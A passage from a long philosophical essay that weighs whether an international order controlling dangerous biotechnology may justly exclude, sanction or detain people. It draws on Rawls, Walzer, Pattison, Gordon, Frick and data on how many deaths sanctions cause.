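Other critics think Rawls admits societies that he should reject. Within a liberal country, citizens tolerate each other's religions and philosophies. Tan argues that this toleration doesn't extend to political systems that deny liberal rights, because accepting a political theory means regarding its rivals as mistaken. He therefore thinks Rawls is wrong to ask liberal peoples to tolerate a hierarchical government as they would tolerate a religion. The government of Kazanistan imposes its illiberal view on people who may disagree.

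Rawls replies that a group can deserve equal treatment from other groups even if its own members are unequal. His example is a government that consults the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a dissatisfied Catholic can leave the Church much more easily than a dissatisfied citizen can leave her country.

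Tan is right that liberals should not pretend to approve of governments that deny people a vote, but members can criticise a government without excluding it. If the order exists to prevent a catastrophe, excluding every illiberal state would leave many laboratories outside the safeguards and give their governments less reason to cooperate. Even someone who thinks Rawls's society is too tolerant to be fully just could support an equally broad agreement on dangerous technology.

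### Living with outlaw states

The philosopher Henry Shue objects that Rawls has principles for fighting outlaw states but none for living peacefully with them. Some governments oppress their own people without threatening anyone else. Shue asks whether peoples and the less aggressive outlaw states could avoid war by agreeing on minimal terms that both sides had reason to accept.

Rawls discusses a peaceful outlaw state in a footnote. He imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs that harms none of its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He would first try to persuade its rulers that they can't take part in international cooperation unless they honour human rights. If the abuses were extreme and sanctions failed, he would accept intervention. These steps are meant to change the society, so they don't cover how to deal with its government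 in the meantime.

Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Outlaw states*, report that on Rawls's theory some duties, such as the duty to honour treaties, do not apply towards outlaw states. This matters a great deal for dangerous technologies, because an oppressive government that expected others to break their promises would have no reason to admit inspectors or give up a weapon. Members of the order who want such a government to secure its laboratories must be able to make binding promises to it.

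Shue recognises that a repressive government might accept peaceful terms only if others left its abuses unchallenged. The members could concede less by keeping those abuses separate from the peace terms. They might promise not to attack a government that allows inspections, but continue to condemn its prisons and refuse to sell it weapons. Some governments would reject even that, and the members would then have to decide how far to stay silent about abuses in order to make laboratories safer.

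### Whether the peace would last

Rawls wanted a peace that lasts because peoples accept its rules as fair. He distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, in which each side keeps the rules only while it is too weak to gain by breaking them. McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019), in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, argues that Rawls's Society of Peoples could decline into a *modus vivendi*. She thinks he pays too little attention to inequality, which could leave some countries at the mercy of others.

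She illustrates the danger of a *modus vivendi* with an imaginary country, Haplessburg, which joins the order because it lacks natural resources and wants protection. As it comes to depend on the others, it loses power, until leaving would do it too much harm even though membership no longer benefits it. It might then start a war out of desperation, or a stronger country might attack first because it expects a war.

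Calder could end up in a similar position. If it closed its laboratories and bought all its DNA from companies in member states, those states could later raise the price or threaten to stop supplies. Its government would have a strong motive to reopen the laboratories in secret. The members could prevent this by guaranteeing supplies in a treaty and using companies in several countries, so no single government could cut Calder off.

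Rawls expects peoples to become more loyal to the rules as they see others keep them. He also relies on history, claiming that firmly established liberal democracies have not fought each other since 1800. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, asks whether the same peace could include decent peoples. She finds the idea sound in theory but the evidence weak, because she could identify only Oman, Qatar and Singapore as examples of decent peoples.

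Rawls acknowledges that liberal democracies have often fought undemocratic states. He also agrees with the French political theorist Raymond Aron that this kind of peace lasts only if it includes every society, since one strong, expansionist state is enough to restart preparations for war. An order that excludes a powerful state therefore remains insecure until that state joins or changes.

McKittrick-Sweitzer proposes two changes. She would let members intervene when one country imposes unjust inequalities on another, not only when a government violates human rights. She would also let all reasonable citizens take part in the Society's public discussions, including those whose governments are not members. A Norvian biologist who favoured inspections could then help shape the rules while her government still refused them. Her participation would give the members better information and might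 win support for the rules inside Norvia, though it could expose her to punishment at home.

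## May people be excluded for what their rulers or neighbours might do?

If the members of an order cut off trade with Norvia because its government refused safeguards, a Norvian biologist who had argued for inspections would pay more for food, and so would other Norvians, most of whom had nothing to do with the decision. Someone defending the embargo could say that Norvians share responsibility for what their government does, or that the harm to them, though undeserved, prevents something much worse.

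In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) distinguishes two justifications for harming someone, liability and lesser evil. A person is liable to a harm if she has lost her right against it because she is responsible for a threat, so others do not wrong her by inflicting it. When others harm someone as a lesser evil, she still has that right, and they override it. Extreme stakes might justify overriding it, but this is harder to defend than harming someone who is liable, so it matters how many people in a dangerous country are liable.

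### Attackers, innocent threats and bystanders

In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson compared several kinds of people whom you might have to harm to save your own life. A culpable attacker might drive a truck at you because he wants you dead. An innocent threat endangers you through no choice of his own, like a man who has been pushed off a cliff and will crush you when he lands. A bystander is not part of the threat, though you might survive by using her as a shield.

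Thomson held that you may kill the attacker and the falling man, since both would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, but that you may not kill the bystander. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan disagrees about the falling man. He ties liability to moral responsibility, and the falling man has not done anything. McMahan contrasts him with a careful motorist whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. She isn't to blame, but she chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally go out of control. McMahan thinks this is enough to make her liable to be killed if either she or the pedestrian must die.

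A dangerous country contains culpable people, innocent threats and bystanders. Suppose Norvia's health minister vetoes safeguards to save money. She has chosen to expose everyone else to a grave risk, so she is liable to lose a lot, including her foreign bank accounts. A laboratory technician who unknowingly carries an engineered virus home is an innocent threat. Thomson would allow others to use force to stop him boarding a plane, while McMahan would need a different justification, such as the one for quarantine. A fisherman who has never heard of the laboratories is a bystander.

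Most subjects of a dangerous government are more like the fisherman than the minister, although many of them pay taxes that support the laboratories. Seth Lazar's *Just War Theory* describes the traditional view of war, on which nobody may target civilians but soldiers on every side may target each other. McMahan's view challenges both rules, because it implies that some civilians may be liable to attack and that a soldier fighting off an unjust invasion may not be. Pattison's *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015) reports McMahan's suggestion that many adult civilians have played enough of a part in their state's injustice to have no valid complaint about the hardship of economic sanctions, even if they are not liable to military attack.

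However, liability has limits. A taxpayer might be liable to bear higher prices but not to lose her life, and her baby is not liable to any harm.

### Responsibility for a government

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller gives one argument for holding citizens responsible. He imagines an employee-controlled firm where most employees vote to keep a process that pollutes a river, while a minority prefers a cleaner, more expensive one. Miller thinks the minority should still help pay for the clean-up, because they had a fair chance to influence the decision and they share the firm's benefits. A Norvian who voted against her government could be in a similar position.

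In *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), Anna Stilz argues that citizens can owe a share of the cost of their state's wrongs without being to blame for them. Her argument relies less on what citizens gain than on whether the state acts in their name. She thinks it does if it protects their basic rights and lets them take part in making its laws, even when they oppose a particular policy.

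Miller and Stilz mainly discuss who should pay to put things right. If Norvia has 20 million people, a fine equal to the $400 million annual cost of its safeguards would come to $20 per person. Their arguments could support a fine of that size, but they give much less support to an embargo that kills people, because being on the losing side of an election does not make anyone liable to be killed.

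Both arguments are weaker where people can't vote, speak or leave. People who can't vote have no fair chance to change the policy, and where critics go to prison, silence is not evidence of support. Staying in a country may seem to show acceptance of its government, but people can leave only if another country admits them. If the members of an order close their borders to an excluded people, they can't treat those who stay as willing supporters of the regime.

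Citizens of a democracy are more responsible for their government than a dictator's subjects are for theirs, yet the dictator may be far more dangerous. The members could justify moderate economic pressure more easily to Norvian voters than to people living under a tyrant who was building the same virus as a weapon.

Consent is another possible justification. Gordon (1999), in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*, treats South Africa as a special case because several sections of the black population, who suffered most from the sanctions, openly supported them. She compares them to a boxer, whose willingness to be hit does not entitle anyone to hit other people. Pattison doubts that even South Africans' support met a demanding standard of consent.

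Some defenders of sanctions appeal to the harm that sanctions prevent. *Are severe sanctions on Russia morally justified?* (Pasternak and Stemplowska, 2022) describes shortages of sugar and sanitary products in Russian shops, rising prices and the threat of unemployment. It argues that serious harm to ordinary Russians is justified if the sanctions stand a chance of stopping the atrocities of war. Those atrocities were already happening, whereas the survival argument usually rests on a prediction, so its defenders also have to show that the prediction is good enough to act on.

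### Detention on suspicion

Bostrom considers what governments might do if almost anyone could destroy a city. One extreme measure would be to lock people up in advance, for instance whenever "some set of unreliable indicators" suggested a more than 1 per cent chance that they would attempt such an act. He predicts, without endorsing it, that after the ruin of a few great cities the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That ratio roughly matches the 1 per cent threshold, since detaining people who each have exactly a 1 per cent chance of being plotters means detaining 99 innocent people for each plotter.

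The innocent detainees are not liable, because they pose no threat. The others may not all be liable either. Someone who has started to assemble a weapon is responsible for a threat, but someone who has only the temperament of a mass murderer has not yet done anything.

Even a ratio of a hundred innocent people flagged for each dangerous one would require an extraordinarily accurate test. Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose a test identifies 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 7,920 of them but also flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each dangerous person it found.

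| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | about 10 |

The ratio is so poor because innocent people far outnumber plotters. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a person the test flags has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a plotter. A government that detained people only when that chance was above 1 per cent could not detain anyone on this test alone. The test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent to reach that threshold.

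The test also misses 80 plotters, and if any one of them could kill everyone, imprisoning 8 million innocent people might not save the world.

The test's accuracy would be hard to check, because very few people have ever tried to destroy civilisation and so there are few known cases to try it on. Detention would also hide the test's mistakes, since an innocent person in prison can't show that she would have done nothing if free.

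Governments could instead test only people who can use the technology. Among a million laboratory workers, the same test would be expected to find about one plotter and flag 1,000 innocent people. The ratio is no better, but 1,000 people suffer instead of 8 million. This works only while the technology requires specialised equipment and skill, which Bostrom thinks might be true for the first several years. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must already assess whether staff with access to them are suitable. Bostrom points out that other countries need not follow the same rules, so a dangerous person could look for a country with laxer ones.

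How the flagged people are treated matters even more. Bostrom says in his notes that a government could merely keep weak suspects away from the necessary equipment and materials, or require only people on a list to wear surveillance tags. Most of the 8 million people in the example would never have wanted a DNA synthesis machine, and those who did could appeal. A false-alarm rate too high to justify prison may therefore be tolerable when the penalty is a refused purchase.

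### Excluding people by nationality

Excluding people by nationality is easier than testing them one by one. Suppose one nation of 400 million people contains 4,000 would-be destroyers, ten times the rate elsewhere. If the members of an order barred all of that nation's citizens from laboratories, they would exclude about 100,000 innocent people for each would-be destroyer. They would also miss the 7,600 would-be destroyers in the rest of the world, almost two-thirds of the total.

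Nationality is a poor test here, although the statistical difference is real, and some people would object to it even if it were a better one. Two biologists may have the same training, spotless record and job offer, yet the rule admits one and rejects the other because of where she was born. Nothing she does can answer the suspicion. She objects that others treat her as a sample of a population but judge her colleague as an individual.

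An imperfect test applied to everyone also produces errors, but it spreads them across the whole population. Under a rule about nationality, the errors fall on the same people every time, and those people may already face suspicion at borders and from employers. Some rules about groups avoid this effect. Insurers charge young drivers more, but everyone who lives long enough passes through both age groups, so the rule treats people roughly equally over a lifetime.

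States distinguish between nationalities when they issue visas, and a defender of exclusion could say that laboratory access is no different. She could also argue that nationality is relevant because some governments force their citizens abroad to hand over what they learn. This argument is better because it concerns a ruler's conduct instead of a people's character, but it doesn't justify excluding someone who fled that government or left the country as a child. The members could reduce the danger by checking, for every researcher, who pays her and whether her relatives are vulnerable to threats.

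In 2008 the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain university courses and nuclear sites, after the UN Security Council had called on states to stop Iranians from receiving specialised training that could help their country's nuclear programme. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the ban was unlawful discrimination. The government could still keep sensitive knowledge from particular people for reasons that applied to them individually.

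### How many people sanctions kill

Economic sanctions provide the best evidence of what exclusion does to civilians. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, in years with and without sanctions by the United States, the European Union or the UN. It adjusted for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends, and factors such as income, girls' schooling, democracy and war.

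Unilateral sanctions, meaning those that the United States or the EU imposed without parallel UN sanctions, caused an estimated 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). The central estimate is 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and more than five times the average number of people killed in battle each year over the same period.

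Children under five, who cannot be liable for what their rulers do, account for 51 per cent of the deaths the researchers attribute to sanctions since 1970. The harm also grows the longer sanctions last. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 per cent in the first three years and by more than 10 per cent from the seventh year onwards.

The researchers could not run an experiment, so the main difficulty is to show that the sanctions caused the deaths. A government that attracts sanctions may also be ruining its hospitals. They used several methods to deal with this:

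- They gave more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They looked for rising death rates before the sanctions began, which would suggest another cause, and found no significant rise.
- They used voting in the UN General Assembly. Countries that vote very differently from the United States and the EU are more likely to face their sanctions, so the researchers could estimate the effect of sanctions from differences in votes, as long as those differences don't affect health in some other way.

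Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that each method depends on assumptions that could be wrong. For example, governments hostile to the West may also choose worse economic policies, though they report that the effect remains significant in most versions of the analysis that control for such policies. They also warn that results from past sanctions may not apply to future ones, because the reasons for imposing sanctions have changed. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, funded the work, and Rodríguez declares that he is an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. In *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to the same journal, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) call the evidence compelling.

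The effects depended heavily on the type of sanction. Restrictions on weapons had a significant effect in only two of seven age groups, and a weaker effect than other sanctions when the researchers analysed them together. This fits the distinction between denying a group a technology and denying it the benefits of trade.

The researchers found no significant effect for UN sanctions, but they caution that this doesn't show such sanctions are harmless. Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* says the sanctions on Iran before 2015 shattered its health system. The Security Council reimposed UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Withholding aid can also kill. Stanford University (2025) summarises a separate study of poor countries, which found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more could cancel 64 per cent of progress against maternal deaths and 26 per cent against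 deaths of children under five.

Estimates for single countries can be badly wrong. Gordon cited an estimate that the sanctions imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 killed 237,000 Iraqi children. In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded from later surveys that child mortality in Iraq had not risen greatly during the sanctions, and that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated survey data. The study by Rodríguez and colleagues covers many more countries, so it depends less on any one government's statistics, but for much of the world it still uses mortality rates estimated from surveys and censuses.

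### Gordon and Pattison on sanctions

Gordon's moral argument doesn't depend on the Iraqi figure. She compares sanctions to a siege, in which soldiers eat first and the young, the old and the sick die first. The just war tradition requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, but a siege harms the least dangerous people in order to influence the most powerful.

Defenders of sanctions may reply that they don't intend the suffering sanctions cause. The doctrine of double effect allows people to cause harm that they foresee if they don't aim at it, don't use it as a means, and have a good enough reason. A pilot who bombs a military base may know that a stray bomb could hit a nearby school, but the raid would succeed just as well if the school survived. Gordon argues that sanctions on a whole economy are different, because they are meant to put pressure on rulers by damaging the economy.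 In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), she adds the Kantian objection that such sanctions use innocent people merely as a means.

She also doubts that sanctions work. The largest study she cites found that they contributed to compliance about a third of the time, and the political scientist Robert Pape estimated that they clearly succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. People often rally behind their leaders when foreigners try to coerce them, as Italians did behind Mussolini in the 1930s.

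Gordon's objection to punishing countries for possible weapons is directly relevant to the survival argument. By the late 1990s, the case against Iraq was that it had the means to make chemical and biological weapons, not that it was using them. Gordon replies that any country that makes medicines or pesticides has such means, so the same reasoning would justify sanctions against almost every country. Following the theologian John Howard Yoder, she requires that an offence be actual and not only possible. This seems too strict for a laboratory that could leak a deadly virus, because the danger exists before the leak. But her argument is a good reason to require evidence of unsafe laboratories or a weapons programme, not merely of a chemical industry.

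Pattison defends sanctions with qualifications. He denies that the sender's intentions matter much in themselves, which greatly weakens the argument from double effect. He also points out that, by Gordon's own account, her objection to using people as a means does not apply when the aim is to prevent the deaths of innocent people. An exclusion that prevented a catastrophe would fall within this exception. The disagreement would then be mostly about whether the exclusion would work, and Gordon's evidence on this is discouraging.

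In his main argument, Pattison compares sanctions with the alternatives. A summary from the University of Edinburgh (2018) gives the example of a state that is about to develop nuclear weapons. Other states could go to war, which would kill innocent people on all sides, or do nothing, which might leave many more at risk. Since some innocent people will suffer whatever happens, Pattison asks which response distributes the harm most fairly. Sanctions may do better than war if they make millions of people somewhat poorer instead of killing thousands. He admitted in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs that sanctions were probably the hardest option to assess, because they vary so much.

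The mortality study, published ten years after Pattison's article, weakens his case for broad economic sanctions. If half the people sanctions kill are under five, sanctions distribute harm unfairly, even if most of the population loses only some income. Sanctions could still be better than a war that would kill more children.

George Lopez's *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply to Gordon, attributes the damage to poor design and implementation and does not accept that sanctions are wrong in principle. Gordon herself exempts measures that affect only political and military leaders, such as freezing their foreign bank accounts. But Dursun Peksen's *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions* argues that targeted sanctions also often fail, and that opposition groups and marginalised people suffer much of the harm while the elite stays protected.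 The government may also respond with more repression. In Norvia, the people most likely to suffer would then include those who were campaigning for inspections.

The members could bear more of the burden themselves. McMahan, in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, denies that soldiers with unjust aims may kill extra civilians to reduce their own risks. Members whose aim is just have a stronger position, but Pattison's concern for fair distribution still applies to them. If they could make the world equally safe by closing some of their own profitable laboratories, or by blocking only Norvia's purchases of DNA machines, an embargo that harmed Norvian infants would be unfair.

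## Can the survival of everyone override the rights of the excluded?

Most people in a dangerous country are not liable to be harmed for what their government does. If the members of an order harm them anyway, they have to defend the harm as a lesser evil that overrides rights these people still have. The fifth premise of the survival argument depends on this defence. In the earlier example with 8 billion people, exclusion saved 35 million expected lives overall, but the excluded group lost 3 million on balance. Many people would hesitate to accept that trade even if they trusted the figures.

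### Hardin's lifeboat

In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin argued bluntly for leaving outsiders to their fate. He compared each rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 10 more, while another 100 swim nearby and beg to get in. If the passengers take everyone, the boat sinks and they all drown. If they take ten, they must decide which ten, and they lose the spare room that might save them in an emergency. Hardin would admit nobody, guard against boarding parties, and let any passenger who felt guilty give up his own seat.

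Hardin argued against food aid and immigration. He expected that if poor countries could always get food from abroad, their populations would keep growing until they faced worse shortages. He answered the objection that poor people shouldn't suffer for their rulers' mistakes by saying that blame was "simply not relevant".

His forecast was only partly right. He warned that aid might help India's population double from 600 million to 1.2 billion in 28 years. The 2011 census counted 1.21 billion people, but the ever-worsening food emergencies he predicted did not follow. Indian women now have about two children on average, down from about five when he wrote.

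Nell (1975), in *Lifeboat Earth*, used the same image but concluded that people have a duty to try to prevent famine deaths, and that those who do nothing will bear some of the blame. Onora Nell, now better known as Onora O'Neill, began from the right not to be killed unjustifiably. She argued that on a boat with enough for everyone, passengers who withhold water from someone until he dies have killed him. If the boat doesn't carry enough, some deaths may be unavoidable, and it may be justifiable to choose who lives.

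Before accepting Hardin's conclusion, the passengers should check whether the boat is really full. How they came to be in it also matters, because if they took it from the people now in the water, they have no better claim to the seats than those people do.

The lifeboat is a poor model for dangerous technology because people can't share a seat the way they can share safety from a pandemic. A country that accepts inspections makes the others safer and takes nobody's place. A closer comparison is a swimmer carrying a lit flare towards a boat that is leaking fuel. The passengers may refuse to let the flare aboard, but if the swimmer drops it, they have no reason to keep him out. If the fuel has spread across the water, keeping him out doesn't protect anyone, because the flare can ignite the fuel from there.

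### Supreme emergency

The best-known account of when survival justifies harming innocent people comes from the ethics of war. *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977) takes the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and limits it to dangers that are both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. The imminent loss of a province would not qualify, nor would a country's possible enslavement in fifty years.

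Walzer's example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. Nazi Germany was winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that reached their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so Britain had to either bomb cities or give up its air offensive. Walzer thinks its leaders could justifiably attack cities if they had looked for alternatives and found none. He also thinks they would still have been violating the rights of the people they killed, and should admit it.

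Walzer holds that the emergency could justify bombing German cities only while it lasted. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and he argues that most of the deaths came after the emergency had passed. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany, and Churchill acknowledged that this had opened other ways to win, but the raids continued until 1945.

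Human extinction easily passes the test of horror, but imminence is much harder to establish. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. Inspections would achieve four-fifths of the risk reduction without killing anyone, so on Walzer's terms the members could not choose an exclusion that killed 5 million people.

International law has a similar test. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected such a plea from Hungary, which had abandoned a dam project on the Danube for fear of environmental damage. The court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was already certain and inevitable.

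That standard is too strict for an engineered virus, because by the time its escape is certain, it may be too late to stop it. Walzer has a looser test for striking first against a hostile army, "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He thinks Israel met this test before it attacked Egypt in June 1967. But the test concerns attacks on soldiers, so it doesn't permit anyone to starve civilians.

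In a preface added in 2006, Walzer went further in defending force short of war, such as the arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq after 1991. He thought a reasonable perception of danger could justify these measures. He noted that the embargo also reduced supplies of food and medicine, but thought a better design could have avoided this. If he is right, the more harm members will do, the stronger the evidence they need. Moderately good evidence might justify keeping DNA synthesis machines from a government, while cutting off its people's medicine would require a supreme emergency.

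### Emergencies without an end

Nobody can uninvent a technology, so the danger it creates may last as long as civilisation does. Walzer faced this problem with nuclear weapons and wrote that supreme emergency had become "a permanent condition". He thought threatening to destroy cities was immoral, but tolerated nuclear deterrence because he saw no practical alternative.

Walzer's argument about deterrence is a weak precedent for permanent exclusion, because he stressed that deterrence does not injure or confine the people it threatens. He doubted that anyone would accept it for long if governments had to kill millions of people periodically to keep it working. An embargo that killed 5 million people would be much more like those periodic killings than like deterrence without them. If emergencies suspend rights, a permanent emergency would also leave people with no rights at all.

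Members also cause some emergencies themselves. American officials defended the bombing of Hiroshima by arguing that far more people would die if the war went on. Walzer replies that the United States was itself threatening to do much of this killing, because it insisted on unconditional surrender. He thinks it owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. Members would be in a similar position if they raced each other to build a dangerous technology and then excluded outsiders because the race had become too dangerous. They should try slowing down first. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state likewise cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the situation.

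Fear is not a reliable guide to danger either. Walzer cites a 1941 opinion poll on reprisals against German cities. About three-quarters of people in some rural areas of northern England that had barely been bombed wanted reprisals, compared with 45 per cent in heavily bombed central London.

*Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) discusses critics who worry about self-serving claims of supreme emergency. Stephen Nathanson argues that almost anyone in an urgent and threatening situation will think it is a supreme emergency. Many Americans would have said so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably would have too. C. A. J. Coady asks why Walzer should allow the supreme emergency exemption to states but not to rebel groups. Both critics conclude that nobody should have it.

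*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether enemies could use the same argument. Suppose an embargo is slowly destroying a small people. Its leaders could claim that they face a supreme emergency and must build the forbidden weapon to end it. The order's members can point out that the weapon endangers everyone, but they can't reject the claim merely because outsiders make it.

Brian Orend proposes treating such acts as wrong but excusable, because people in terror of death act on instinct. Primoratz answers that governments decide in committees to bomb cities, with time to compare the options. This is even more true of an embargo, which members may renew every year.

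Primoratz would keep the exemption but narrow it, allowing attacks on civilians only to prevent what he calls a moral disaster, meaning the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. This makes the danger easier to identify. Extinction would qualify, but the order's members would still have to show that it was likely enough and that harming innocent people would prevent it.

### How many lives make a difference

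Walzer's view resembles threshold deontology. Deontologists believe some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the threshold version, in which nobody may kill one innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible or even mandatory if enough people would otherwise die.

Larry Alexander's basic worry about threshold deontology, as Hurd (2018) summarises it in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, is that the threshold is arbitrary and that deontologists add it only to escape devastating counterexamples. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, someone may kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999, and it is hard to see what is special about the last life.

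A defender can reply that many important distinctions have no exact boundary. Nobody can name the day a child becomes mature, but toddlers plainly aren't mature and most forty-year-olds are. The more practical worry is that members of an order can place a vague threshold wherever it suits their policy.

It is also unclear what to count when the danger is uncertain, but counting expected lives is more reasonable than counting everyone who might die. If members counted everyone who might die, the 8 billion lives at stake would exceed almost any threshold, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. Compared with doing nothing, exclusion saves 40 million expected lives and kills 5 million people, or eight saved for each person killed. Compared with inspections, it saves only 8 million more expected lives, or 1.6 for each person killed. Alexander's description rules out killing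 one person to save two or three, so a threshold deontologist should reject this exclusion as long as inspections are available.

Someone might object that the members don't kill anyone by refusing to sell medicine. This is more plausible if they only stop selling their own products than if they also stop ships from other countries. Stopping ships prevents people from getting medicine they would otherwise have had, which is closer to killing than to failing to help.

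*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer, 2009) argues that two actions can each be wrong on their own even though doing both is permissible. Suppose closing country A's laboratories would cost 1 million lives in A and save 2 million in B, while closing B's would do the reverse. Either closure alone sacrifices one population for the other, but together they save a net 1 million lives in each country. Huemer thinks consequentialism offers the most natural solution. Whether or not he is right, the case suggests that restrictions on a dangerous technology are easier to justify when everyone accepts them, because those who bear the costs also receive the benefits.

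Rejecting thresholds doesn't avoid these difficulties, because almost any policy might kill someone. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a blog essay, asks whether an absolutist may take a small risk of killing one innocent person to save the rest of the world. If any such risk is forbidden, the absolutist must let the world perish to avoid a remote chance of one death. If only acts certain to kill are forbidden, the rule permits extremely reckless acts. Forbidding only risks above some level brings back the problem of where to set the threshold.

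### Whose complaint is stronger

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to compare harms without adding them up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints don't combine to outweigh a very serious one.

Contractualists disagree about whether the strength of a complaint about risk depends on how a policy affects a person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or on the harm that someone eventually suffers (the *ex post* view). Scanlon took the *ex post* view in 1998 but later moved towards the *ex ante* view.

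In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks doctors may choose it because it gives every child better prospects. If doctors already knew which 1,000 children it would fail to protect, those children could reasonably reject it.

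The table applies the *ex ante* view to the case in which exclusion kills 5 million of the group's 400 million people. It shows the change in each person's chance of dying, compared with including the group and doing nothing else.

| Policy | Person in the group | Person elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | up 0.75 percentage points | down 0.5 points |
| Inspections | down 0.4 points | down 0.4 points |

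Exclusion adds 1.25 percentage points to the risk of death for each person in the group and removes 0.5, because it makes less likely a catastrophe that would kill them too. Each therefore faces a net increase of 0.75 points, which gives them a stronger complaint than someone elsewhere, who would lose only 0.5 points of safety if the members did not exclude the group. It doesn't matter that there are nineteen times as many people elsewhere. The group can therefore reasonably reject the exclusion, even though it saves 35 million expected lives overall.

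On the *ex ante* view, if exclusion killed fewer than 4 million people, those elsewhere would have the stronger complaint, and the members could go ahead. If the members counted total lives instead, exclusion would be worthwhile up to 40 million deaths. The *ex ante* view therefore protects the excluded group much more, but it does not let the group veto every policy that leaves it worse off. The group's case is stronger still if inspections are possible, because exclusion would then reduce the safety of each person in the group by 1.15 points and increase everyone else's by only 0.1.

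Averages also hide the strongest complaints. Suppose 40 million people in the group are under five and half of the 5 million deaths are among them, roughly the share that Rodríguez and colleagues found for deaths from sanctions. Each of these children would have a 6.25 per cent chance of dying from the exclusion. Members who knew this could not justify the policy to these children by describing the prospects of an average adult.

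The *ex post* view leads to a more extreme result. Exclusion will certainly kill somebody, whose complaint is the loss of her whole life, but it has only a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe. If members discount the complaints of the catastrophe's potential victims for this low probability and do not add complaints together, they could not exclude the group even if doing so killed only one person. This is difficult to accept when the alternative is a greater risk of human extinction. By the same reasoning, a government could hardly build a large bridge, since somebody will probably die during construction.

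Frick's safeguard seems more useful. He rejects policies that include a step nobody could justify to the person it harms at the time. In his example, a lottery that selects people for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's chances in advance, but researchers would later have to seize a particular person and kill her. An embargo could include such a step, for instance if a customs officer had to turn back insulin on its way to a particular hospital. A ban on DNA synthesis machines would rarely require anything similar.

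Frick doesn't think contractualism is the whole of morality, so he allows that a very large total benefit might sometimes outweigh a complaint that contractualism would uphold. The survival of humanity would be an obvious candidate. But members who relied on this argument would be weighing total benefits again, and would need good evidence that survival depended on exclusion.

### Human rights in an emergency

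Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, lets a state suspend some of its obligations during an officially proclaimed "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The state may suspend them only as far as the situation strictly requires, and must tell the other parties to the treaty what it has suspended and why. Its measures must not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. Neither this list nor the one in the UN Charter includes nationality.

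A state may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life, freedom of thought and religion, and freedom from torture and slavery. A government facing an engineered pandemic could restrict travel or stop a biologist from publishing instructions for making a virus, but it could not torture her to find out who else had them. The covenant does not rule out all killing, however, because it only forbids killing people "arbitrarily". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, stated in 2001 that suspensions must be exceptional and temporary, so a state could not easily use Article 4 to defend indefinite exclusion.

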